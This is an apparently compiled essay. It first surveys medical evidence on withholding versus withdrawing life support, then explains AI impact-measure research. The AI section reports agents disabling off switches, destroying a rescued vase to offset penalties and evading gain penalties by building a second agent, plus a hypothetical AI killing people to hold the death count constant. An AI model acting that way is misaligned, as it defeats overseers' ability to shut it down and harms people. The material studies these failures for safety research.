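In *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Asia*, Phua, Joynt and colleagues (2015) asked intensive care doctors whether withholding treatment is ethically different from withdrawing it. In *Physicians' experiences and perceptions about withholding and withdrawal life-sustaining treatment*, Ketchaikosol, Pinyopornpanish and colleagues (2024) asked the same question of doctors from all specialties at a Thai university hospital.

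Two other teams asked doctors whether they agreed that stopping treatment is ethically equivalent to not starting it. Rosenberg, Mateyo and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudes, beliefs, and practices toward end-of-life care*, asked doctors in sub-Saharan Africa whether they agreed that stopping a life support measure "once it has been started" is ethically no different from "forgoing (not starting)" it. Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, asked about critically ill children, using the statement "To withhold and to withdraw life-sustaining treatment are ethically equivalent."

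| Where | When | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2010 | 1,156 of 1,880 (62%) | 59% found withdrawing more ethically problematic |
| 16 Asian countries and regions | May–December 2012 | 1,465 (59.6% response) | 74.5% saw an ethical difference |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | From June 2021 | 53 of 78 (68%) | 21% agreed that there is no difference |
| One Thai hospital | June–October 2022 | 251 of 655 (38%) | 54.2% saw an ethical difference |
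| Nine Swedish intensive care units | August–September 2024 | 55 of 360 (15%) | 89% agreed that the two are equivalent |

These percentages are not directly comparable. A doctor who calls withholding and withdrawing treatment "ethically different" might think withdrawing is better. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that 79% of their respondents disagree with the ethicists who consider the two equivalent, but that figure may include doctors who chose the middle of the five-point scale. They also recruited through their own professional contacts, so their 53 respondents may not represent the region.

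The Swedish survey found the most support for equivalence but had the lowest response rate. Doctors with a settled view on the ethics may have been more likely to reply. The respondents' answers were also not fully consistent. About 49 of the 55 (89%) agreed that withholding and withdrawing are equivalent, but only about 40 rejected the statement that withdrawing is more acceptable. At least nine doctors therefore endorsed equivalence without rejecting a statement that contradicts it.

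### What doctors do

Phua and colleagues also asked what doctors do for patients with no real chance of recovering a meaningful life. About 70% said they often or almost always withhold treatment from such patients, and 21% said they often or almost always withdraw it.

Hospital records show a smaller gap. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covers 12,850 patients in 36 countries who died in 2015–16 or whose doctors limited their treatment. Doctors withheld treatment from 44.1% of them and withdrew it from 36.4%. The withdrawal rate ranged from 52.8% in Northern Europe to 5.8% in Latin America.

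Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues (2025), in *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income*, analysed the deaths in the same data. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 42.6% of the patients who died in high-income countries, 17.1% in upper-middle-income countries and 10.8% in lower-middle-income countries. But in the last group, 70.7% of the deaths followed a failed attempt at resuscitation, so doctors there seldom withheld or withdrew treatment. Among patients whose treatment was limited, the share with a withdrawal was about 53%, 29% and 40% respectively. The 40% comes from just 42 patients, but it suggests that part of the gap between rich and poor countries reflects how often doctors limit treatment at all, rather than a particular reluctance to withdraw it. The researchers counted patients who had treatment both withheld and withdrawn only as withdrawals,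 so these figures understate how often doctors withhold treatment.

In Singapore, whether doctors appear reluctant to stop treatment depends on which treatments researchers count. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Fong, Kueh and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,907 intensive care patients between 2014 and 2019. Doctors withheld treatment from 13.0% and withdrew it from 6.2%, but most of the withholding consisted of do-not-resuscitate orders. Doctors withdrew ventilators more often than they withheld them (495 patients versus 186).

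Doctors also tend to withdraw and withhold treatment from different kinds of patients. At a Danish unit for patients with brain injuries, *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* found that doctors withdrew treatment from 17.9% of patients and withheld it from 7.2%. Those in the withheld group were older and had more other illnesses. Sviri and colleagues cite a European study of patients aged 80 and over, in which 30-day mortality was 93.1% when doctors withdrew treatment and 53.1% when they withheld it. Doctors seem to withdraw treatment from patients who are closer to death, so the frequency of each decision is a poor measure of how they would treat two similar patients.

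The Thai survey avoids this problem because every doctor considered the same patient, a 50-year-old man with chronic lung disease who was on a ventilator and still deeply comatose 72 hours after a cardiac arrest. If he had no family and had left no instructions, none of the 251 doctors would have switched off the ventilator, though about 41% would have withheld some further treatment. If his family insisted on withdrawing treatment, 20.7% would have switched off the ventilator, another 23.1% would have stopped all other treatment, and about half would only have withheld new treatment. These doctors were reluctant to stop treatment even when the family insisted, but the survey doesn't show whether they feared doing wrong or getting into trouble.

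### Two experiments with the British public

Members of the public face no legal risk when they judge such cases, and few have learned professional guidelines. For *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* (2024), Strand, Sandman and colleagues recruited 1,404 UK residents online in March 2023. They described patients with a serious disease who benefit, or would benefit, from a medicine that is not cost-effective. Paying for it would mean cutting other treatments.

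The researchers randomly varied whether a public health agency or a physician made the decision in the story, and whether that decision was to withdraw the medicine from patients already taking it or withhold it from patients seeking it. A programming error spoiled the version in which a physician withheld the medicine, which left 1,067 people in three groups.

When the agency withheld the medicine, 29.19% found the decision acceptable, compared with 18.26% when it withdrew the medicine. This difference was statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check. When a physician withdrew the medicine, 25.00% found the decision acceptable. This was significantly higher than when the agency withdrew it, but the difference narrowly lost significance after the same exclusion. Because of the lost group, the experiment cannot show whether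 people distinguish withholding from withdrawing when a physician decides, which is the situation closest to Paula's or Theo's.

Participants also rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The average rating was lower for withdrawing, but the difference was not significant. Perhaps participants saw withdrawing as only slightly worse, and having to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" put people with nearly neutral views on opposite sides. Over 70% of each group rejected the agency's decision, so most participants objected to rationing itself.

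The same respondents then rated their agreement with eleven statements about rationing. The statements used the word "withdraw" for those who had read about withdrawing and "withhold" for the others. In the 2025 paper, Strand and colleagues report the following average ratings, again out of 7.

| Statement, in brief | "Withdraw" | "Withhold" | Judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable if the treatment is medically ineffective | 6.04 | 5.84 | Withholding |
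| 2. Acceptable if it is effective but not cost-effective | 2.68 | 2.71 | Neither |
| 3. Right after a clinical trial, while cost-effectiveness is uncertain | 3.16 | 2.82 | Withholding |
| 4. Acceptable on cost grounds if doctor and patient agreed beforehand | 4.38 | 3.99 | Withholding |
| 5. Ethically acceptable if not cost-effective | 2.62 | 2.63 | Neither |
| 6. All healthcare providers should do it equally | 3.84 | 3.56 | Withdrawing |
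| 7. Individual assessments should affect the decision | 5.17 | 4.89 | Withdrawing |
| 8. Should apply to all patients, for equality | 3.40 | 3.33 | Neither |
| 9. Violates the patient's dignity | 5.34 | 5.23 | Neither |
| 10. Easier if there are alternative treatments | 5.50 | 5.26 | Withholding |
| 11. Psychologically easy | 2.29 | 2.36 | Neither |

The researchers reversed the scores for statements 6, 7 and 9, treating agreement as opposition to rationing, and then averaged all eleven. Overall support was 3.61 for withdrawing and 3.57 for withholding, a difference that was not significant.

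The individual differences are small, and some have little to do with the question. Testing eleven statements makes a chance finding more likely, and the difference on statement 1 is no longer significant after a standard correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by eleven. Statement 3 is about a treatment that has already worked for a patient in a trial, so even the "withhold" version seems to describe taking away something the patient has had. People may simply have disliked the word "withheld". Statement 6 is hard to score, because someone who wants all providers to withdraw a treatment equally may well support withdrawing it.

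Statements 2 and 5 are the most informative because they concern cost without any special circumstance. People who had just judged the agency's decision showed no difference on either. Strand and colleagues suggest that the detailed story brought out a preference that short, general statements did not. They may be right, but the story's seven-point scale did not show a significant preference either. The evidence that the British public objects more to withdrawing than to withholding therefore comes largely from one yes-or-no question.

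### Three possible biases

Psychologists have described several biases that might make people reluctant to stop a treatment.

*Status quo bias* is a preference for the current state of affairs just because it is current. It would make a doctor as reluctant to add a treatment as to stop one. Mr W's consultant, who will neither reduce his treatment nor add to it, fits this pattern. The reluctance to stop should fade if everyone expects treatment to end on a fixed day, because continuing would then be the change.

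*Loss aversion* is a tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone may mind losing £100 more than she would have enjoyed finding it. People who see a treatment as something the patient already has will mind her losing it more than they mind another patient never getting it. Ahlerup and colleagues suggest that this may be why stopping treatment can feel different from not starting it, even to doctors who consider the two ethically equivalent.

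*Omission bias* is a tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine because of a rare side effect, even though the disease it prevents is a greater danger to the child. A doctor with this bias would hesitate to switch off a ventilator but not to let a prescription lapse.

A person might also be responding to the patient's claim to the treatment, which McGee and Carter believe she gained when doctors gave it to her. The explanations make different predictions about three ways ventilation can end.

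| Explanation | A doctor switches it off | A timer runs out and nobody resets it | It stops by accident and nobody restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Reluctance | Little, if people expect it to end | Depends on whether people see treatment or its interruption as the present state |
| Loss aversion | Reluctance | Reluctance | Reluctance |
| Omission bias | Reluctance | Little | Little |
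| The patient has a claim to it | Reluctance | Reluctance, unless the claim was only for a fixed time | Reluctance |

The 2024 experiment fits all four explanations. Patients already on the medicine had something to lose, taking it away changed the status quo, and they may have seemed to have a claim to it. Omission bias fits less well because the agency makes a decision in both versions, but people may still have seen withdrawing the medicine as an act and withholding it as an omission.

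Strand and colleagues argue that status quo bias or withdrawal aversion would lead the public to consistently find withholding more acceptable, but their 2025 results did not show this. A bias need not produce such a consistent pattern, because other considerations can outweigh it. The prior agreement in statement 4 gives the patient less to lose, so loss aversion should have less effect there. The lack of any difference on statements 2 and 5 is better evidence against a general bias. But it is also evidence against the idea that people generally perceive a moral difference, because that perception should have affected those answers too.

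Responses to Statement 11 raise a similar problem. If withdrawing simply feels worse, people should have rated it as psychologically harder than withholding, but they rated the two almost the same. Most physicians in the US survey, however, said that withdrawing was harder. They compared the two decisions directly, and many had experience of them, whereas each British respondent rated only one. A direct comparison can reveal a difference that people would not otherwise notice, or suggest to them that there should be one.

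### Experience, religion and country

Chung and colleagues found that physicians with more experience of dying patients were less likely to see a psychological or ethical difference between stopping treatment and never starting it. If reluctance to stop is a bias, experience may have corrected it, as these doctors learned that the two decisions lead to the same result. But repetition could instead have dulled a sound moral response. Doctors who mind stopping treatment may also avoid this kind of work, and those who specialise in it probably know more about guidelines that treat the two decisions as ethically equivalent. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations; researchers would have to follow the same doctors from the start of their training. Experience of intensive care does not always lead doctors to reject the distinction, since three-quarters of the Asian intensive care doctors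 saw a difference.

US physicians who were more religious were more likely to find withdrawing treatment ethically problematic, but not more likely to find it psychologically difficult. If ethical judgements about stopping were always rationalised discomfort, one would expect these physicians to report more discomfort too, so this is some evidence against that idea. Some of them may instead be applying a principle, like the one in Jewish law against intervening to end a life. That would not make the principle correct or explain why less religious physicians also see a difference.

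*Forgoing life-sustaining treatment* breaks down the Asian survey by country. The share of doctors who saw an ethical difference ranged from 41% in Singapore to 90% in Pakistan, with 49% in Hong Kong and 71% in Japan. A bias that all humans share could not explain this range unless law, training or custom also played a part.

Legal risk is an obvious possible reason that doctors find stopping treatment harder than not starting it. In the African survey, 53% of doctors thought they could face penalties for letting a patient die by stopping treatment, compared with 43% for not starting it. *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon* surveyed intensive care doctors and found that 75% considered withdrawing harder. They said withdrawing is more active, will definitely hasten death and can cause legal trouble, and they also worried about how families,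 society and religion would view it. A doctor who hesitates to stop treatment because she might go to prison is neither biased nor perceiving a moral difference between the acts.

Custom can also change what a doctor owes her patient. Stopping ventilation may break a commitment if families take starting it as a promise to continue, but not if everyone understands it as a trial. Pakistani doctors who reject equivalence and Swedish doctors who endorse it could therefore both be right about the patients they treat. They could also both be repeating what their teachers told them.

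### What an intuition can prove

Fifty-nine percent of US physicians see an ethical difference between stopping and never starting. This does not prove that there is one, but those who consider the two morally equivalent need to explain why so many physicians disagree. They usually attribute the disagreement to bias. But correct moral judgements have psychological causes too, so to discredit the reluctance to stop, they must show that it responds to something morally irrelevant.

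Calling the pattern a bias does not show that it is an error. The term "omission bias" implies that a harmful act is no worse than an equally harmful omission, which many philosophers deny. Someone who does not accept that claim has no reason to regard the pattern as an error. Nor does the term "loss aversion" show an error when a patient has built her life around a drug, because losing it may harm her more than never having had it. Paula had no plans that could be disrupted, so loss aversion looks more like a mistake in her case.

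A better way to show that someone is mistaken is to use their own standards. A doctor might say that she cares only about her patients' interests and wishes, but still treat two patients differently when their interests and wishes are the same. She then has to find another reason for the difference or change one of her judgements. This argument does not work against a doctor who openly believes that starting a treatment creates a commitment.

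### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could extend the 2024 experiment by varying how a treatment ends and how the patient came to have it. Strand and colleagues call for detailed stories that vary prior agreements and how patients gained access to treatment. In one such study, all participants could read about a patient who will die without a ventilator, with his prognosis and wishes kept the same. One group would judge a doctor who never connects him, and the other groups would judge different ways of ending ventilation that has already begun.

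In one version a doctor switches the machine off, and in another a timer runs out and nobody resets it. Both versions should say that the hospital had expected treatment to continue, to keep status quo bias out of the comparison. If people object to switching the machine off but accept letting the timer run out as readily as never connecting the patient, they are distinguishing acts from omissions. If they object equally to both, loss aversion or a belief in the patient's claim is a more likely explanation. Another version, in which the hospital had planned from the start to end treatment that day, would test whether changing the default matters.

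To distinguish loss aversion from a belief that patients have a claim to treatment, the researchers would need cases in which a patient is entitled to the treatment but doesn't have it yet, or has it without being entitled to it. For example, one patient might have won the last ventilator in a fair draw but not yet be connected, while another is already connected, but only because a clerk mixed up two names. If loss aversion explains people's reluctance, they should be more reluctant to take the ventilator from the second patient. If they believe in fair claims, they should be more reluctant to give the first patient's ventilator to someone else.

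Such an experiment would need roughly 1,800 people per group, compared with about 350 in 2024, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change in the story had halved the 11-point gap. Researchers should include doctors as well as the public, and tell all participants that every option is legal.

Afterwards, the researchers could show participants several versions side by side and let them revise their answers. Some who had objected only to switching the machine off might decide that the method does not matter and dismiss their first reaction as a bias. Others might keep their answers and give a reason, such as that the patient won the ventilator fairly. Defenders of equivalence would then have to answer that reason or accept it as another way in which things are not equal.

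## How impact measures produce interference and offsetting

An AI agent can acquire a tendency about stopping processes from the formula used to score it, much as doctors acquire their attitudes to stopping treatment from training, law and custom. This can happen even if the agent's designers never considered the question. Krakovna and colleagues, who introduced the sushi restaurant example, named two such faults *interference* and *offsetting* and traced both to the choice of baseline. They published their paper in 2018 and revised it in 2019 to include a baseline that another team had since proposed.

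### The penalty and its baselines

At each time step, an agent trained with an impact measure receives this total reward:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The action leads to a new state, sₜ₊₁, and the *deviation measure* d is how far that state is from the baseline at the same step, s′ₜ₊₁. The designers choose the weight β, which sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. The agent ignores side effects if β is zero and may do nothing useful if β is very high. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case with another kind of penalty, where agents trained on the penalty alone, with no task reward, ended up with no task success in any run.

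Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent was switched on.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. The results of its earlier actions are part of this baseline.

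"Doing nothing" means taking a *no-op*, an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The stepwise baseline comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which explains that each baseline rests on an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already well arranged when the agent began. For the inaction baseline, it is that people and natural processes will arrange the world well if the agent does nothing. For the stepwise baseline, it is that they will keep doing so in response to what the agent does.

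### Measuring the deviation

A simple deviation measure is *unreachability*, how hard it would be for the agent to get from the actual state to the baseline state. It equals 1 − R, where R is the *reachability* of the baseline state. In a world without chance events, undiscounted reachability is 1 if the agent can reach the baseline state and 0 if it cannot. Discounted reachability also falls with distance, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95.

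Any irreversible action raises unreachability to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every possible state s, and averaging how much harder each has become to reach:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases, which gives four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. An agent that has done nothing can still reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one of the four states, so the penalty is 3/4.

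*Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of goals, each expressed as a reward function. For each goal, the measure compares the most reward the agent could collect from the actual state with the most it could collect from the baseline state, and averages the differences:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all goals g of |V_g(s′ₜ) − V_g(sₜ)|

V_g is the most reward the agent could collect for goal g from a given state. The goals need not include anything the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects, because a broken vase affects every goal that involves the vase.

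The original form of relative reachability penalises only losses, because the max(…, 0) turns any gain into zero, while attainable utility penalises both losses and gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue far more goals than one that has shut down. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. The drawback is that attainable utility also penalises improvements the agent's designers would welcome.

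### The sushi belt

The sushi restaurant is a small grid in which the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

The starting-state baseline makes the agent push the dish off the belt before the diner can eat it. Once he has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Pushing the dish off leaves many of those states reachable, so the penalty is lower. The agent earns 50 points either way, so even a small difference in the penalty is enough to make it interfere.

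Under the inaction baseline, the diner eats the dish, so the agent is not penalized for letting him eat. Pushing the dish off the belt now counts as a deviation, because the agent can no longer reach the states in which the diner has eaten.

### The vase belt

In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want it to take the vase off and then leave it alone. With the inaction baseline, it often does something else:

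1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and earns 50 points.
2. If it had done nothing, the vase would have broken. The actual world therefore differs from the baseline, and the agent pays a penalty at each remaining step.
3. The agent puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. The world now matches the baseline and the penalties stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 point per step and 16 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent never touches the vase, it gets nothing. If it rescues the vase and leaves it safe, it ends with 50 − 16 = 34 points. If it rescues the vase, puts it back, and the penalties stop after three steps, it ends with 47, so its best plan is to rescue the vase and then destroy it.

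Krakovna later came to think that this test partly reflects a badly designed reward. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, she pointed out that the agent earns points for taking the vase off the belt but loses none when it breaks. In her first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward, until she arranged the belt so that the agent could not catch up with the vase. If the agent earned points for every step on which the vase was intact, it would have a reason to keep the vase safe.

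That would work for one vase, but the interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that it would work for larger tasks. If an agent develops a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have, and all of this differs from the inaction baseline. The designers would have to list the good consequences in advance to prevent offsetting through the reward alone. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no settled solution.

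### Why the stepwise baseline avoids both faults

The stepwise baseline compares each action with a no-op taken from the agent's current state. In the sushi restaurant, the belt moves in both cases, so the dish's progress towards the diner adds nothing to the penalty. Pushing the dish off the belt does incur a penalty, because after a no-op the dish would have carried on to the diner.

In the vase test, the agent receives a penalty when it takes the vase off the belt, because a no-op would have left it there. It also receives its 50 points on that step. From then on, the baseline includes the safe vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase stays where it is and the penalty is zero, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

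A direct comparison of states would still miss delayed damage. Suppose an agent wants a vase out of its way and puts it on the belt. At that moment the vase is intact, as it is in the baseline. When the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline has changed to one in which the vase was already on the belt, so it breaks there too and the agent is never penalized.

The solution is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent makes one forecast from the actual state and one from the baseline state. When it puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first forecast and survives in the second, so the agent pays for the damage on the step when it causes it. Krakovna and colleagues combine the states in each forecast into a *rollout value*:

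RV(sₜ) = (1 − γ) · [V(sₜ) + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) + γ² · V(sₜ₊₂) + …]

V is whatever the deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of a particular state. The later states are those that follow from no-ops, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives them less weight the later they occur. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that moment.

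Leaving out the forecasts can make a penalty far too small. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty depends on a single goal, staying on. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, the penalty relative to one no-op is only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second step after a no-op. The penalty relative to actual shutdown is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the γ of 0.996 in their experiments.

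### What happened in the experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations with *tabular Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the reward from each action in each state and updates them as it learns. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and did not explore at all in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired.

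Every deviation measure performed well with the stepwise baseline in both the sushi and vase tests. The starting-state baseline caused no problems in the vase test, since the vase is intact at the start, and the inaction baseline caused none in the sushi test. The table shows the results where the choice of measure mattered, including those from another test where the agent could disable an off switch.

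| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline: takes the dish? | Inaction baseline: puts the vase back? | Inaction baseline: disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | No | Yes | No |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |
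| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |

Unreachability does not make the agent take the dish. The agent cannot restore the starting state even if it saves the dish, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect its choice. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact of the small grid, and that she would normally expect the measure to cause interference.

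Undiscounted relative reachability does not cause offsetting if it penalises only losses of reachability. After the agent rescues the vase, it can still put the vase back and let it break, so it has not lost access to any state in the baseline and has no penalty to offset. Discounting can cause offsetting because states with a broken vase are a few steps further away after the rescue, which counts as a small loss. Penalising all changes in reachability also causes offsetting, because the agent has gained access to states with an intact vase. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to the learning process, which had probably not settled.

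With the inaction baseline, every measure in the table failed at least one test, including these exceptions. When undiscounted relative reachability penalized only losses, the agent passed the vase test but disabled the off switch. With undiscounted unreachability, the agent passed both tests but failed another, in which it had to move a box out of its way. It pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, because moving the box in any direction incurred the maximum penalty.

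An agent with no penalty mostly avoided both faults, scoring 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so the penalties introduced them. The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each test and kept the best-performing one, so a score of 0 means that no value they tried prevented the fault. The high scores are less informative about practice, because the researchers chose β using a measure of safe performance that the designers of a real system would not have.

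Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline because their method of calculating rollouts did not work in that test. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that used attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, a penalty on all changes, and rollouts, and it passed all five of their tests, including the off-switch test. They then changed one design choice at a time. With a starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. With an inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty covered only losses, it disabled the off switch. Their vase test came from Krakovna and colleagues, so the two papers' matching results on offsetting are not fully independent.

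### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline works badly if a no-op is itself dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. If the agent spills coffee over the seats, the forecasts from the actual state and from the baseline both end in a crash. The stain makes no difference once the car is wrecked, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill.

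*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a worse possibility. Under the stepwise baseline, a no-op always has zero penalty, so the agent may treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option. A large task reward for arriving safely could outweigh this, but then the task reward prevents the crash and the impact measure works against that reward.

Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the same problem affects any task that is harmful to interrupt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a sensible default, such as following the road. But a default for driving doesn't help an agent that is cooking or running a ventilator, and they know of no easy way to define one for every task.

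### Research since 2019

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes research on side effects as typically penalising deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. But researchers have not agreed on which baseline to use.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference formally. Under its definition, an impact measure creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task reward, scored only on its side effects, can score higher than it would by following a default such as doing nothing. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no task should stand still, so the measure is faulty if the agent can score higher by taking the dish.

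Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete future tasks, but only those it could also have completed after doing nothing. The agent gains nothing from saving the dish, because if it had done nothing, it would have had no dish. They proved that the method creates no incentive to interfere in environments without chance events, where it has the same effect as relative reachability. They also recommended returning from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline, because the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo the delayed harm of a step its task required.

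Chance events make even the inaction baseline hard to define. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave the example of a diner who has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. The agent should let him eat if he would have come, and leave the sushi intact if he would not have. A baseline that averages over the two possibilities matches neither. In a simulation, researchers can fix the random numbers and compare outcomes under the same chance events, but they can't do that in a real restaurant.

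Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale because the agent must track every pair of states, and a world with 10,000 states has 100 million ordered pairs. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op. Wainwright and Eckersley built a larger test world in which patterns of cells grow and die, sometimes at random. To grade an agent, they compared 1,000 states sampled after it had acted with 1,000 from a run in which it did nothing. The agents they trained tended to cause large side effects, and a simple penalty made them safe only in limited situations.

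Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent would compare a whole plan of fixed length with doing nothing for the same period, and then start again. It could offset changes within a plan but would have no reason to reverse something it did long ago that people may now rely on. They also describe a loophole in penalties on gains. An agent that is not allowed to increase its own abilities can build a second agent to act for it, and the formula may not count what the second agent can do. Penalising all changes kept agents from disabling the off switch, but it is open to this loophole.

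*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and adds a reward for another person's welfare. In one test, an agent moves through a small grid where a person is trapped in a water vat on its shortest route. With no penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the side-effect penalty alone, it left the vat intact and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding the welfare reward to the penalty raised the rate to 99.8%. A penalty for departing from inaction can therefore discourage an agent from stopping harm as well as from causing it.

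*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a penalty modelled on attainable utility above the task, along with aims such as keeping the off switch working. The agent pursues the task only as far as the penalty and those aims allow.

### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the comparison with a default action to language-model agents. They replace attainable utilities with scores from supervising models and adjust the weight of the penalty as they observe mistakes. In some of their tests, which were text-based games, the agent could not choose to do nothing, so they used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the default. This avoids the winding-road problem, but only if somebody can already tell which action is safe.

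Other researchers don't use a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any others. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst. More than half of the runs with unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject.

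A penalty based on this count would avoid both faults. If a colleague deletes an email, the agent's count does not rise, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the deletion. The agent also cannot lower its count by reversing a change, because the count covers every step it took and not just the final state. But someone has to list the changes the user has authorised, and impact measures were meant to spare designers that kind of work, although this list is shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

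Kovalenko and Redchych attach the information to the tools instead, by labelling those with irreversible effects. The agent must ask before using a labelled tool. Designers can write the labels once and use them for many tasks. In Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments, though, small models that never saw the labels learned to ask based on the names of particular tools, and asked much less often when they moved from office software to an online shop.

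## Whether an agent should undo, finish or abandon what it began

An agent scored against the inaction baseline may rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt to break. The same incentive would be far more dangerous in an agent with a larger task. *Low impact*, an Arbital page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical AI told to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. The AI counts the global death rate among the things it should leave unchanged, so after curing cancer it kills enough people to keep the yearly death count constant.

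Suppose that 60 million people a year would die without the AI, 10 million of them from cancer. The cure lowers the count to 50 million, and the AI is penalized for the difference. It can remove the penalty by killing 10 million other people. A penalty that tracked each person separately would discourage this, because the survivors and the victims would both count as changes. But it would still give the AI a reason to withdraw the cure and let the cancer patients die.

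Undoing is wrong here because the purpose of the task was to reduce deaths. Designers could remove every incentive to undo, as the stepwise baseline does, but sometimes an agent ought to undo what it has done.

### A door and a red light

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open on its way out, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should shut the door behind it, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the penalty is based on what would happen if it did nothing afterwards, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then shuts the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the broken vase is already part of the baseline and shutting the door would only delay the agent.

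Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming case. An agent drives along a straight road from A to B and earns its reward at B. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps a constant speed, so doing nothing (a no-op) means driving on. A pedestrian ahead is crossing at a red light. The agent should brake, wait for her to cross and accelerate again.

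Suppose that hitting the pedestrian counts as a deviation of 10 and the car's position counts as 0. The penalty covers only losses, and the stepwise baseline includes forecasts.

| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates away from A (both plans) | 10 | 0 |
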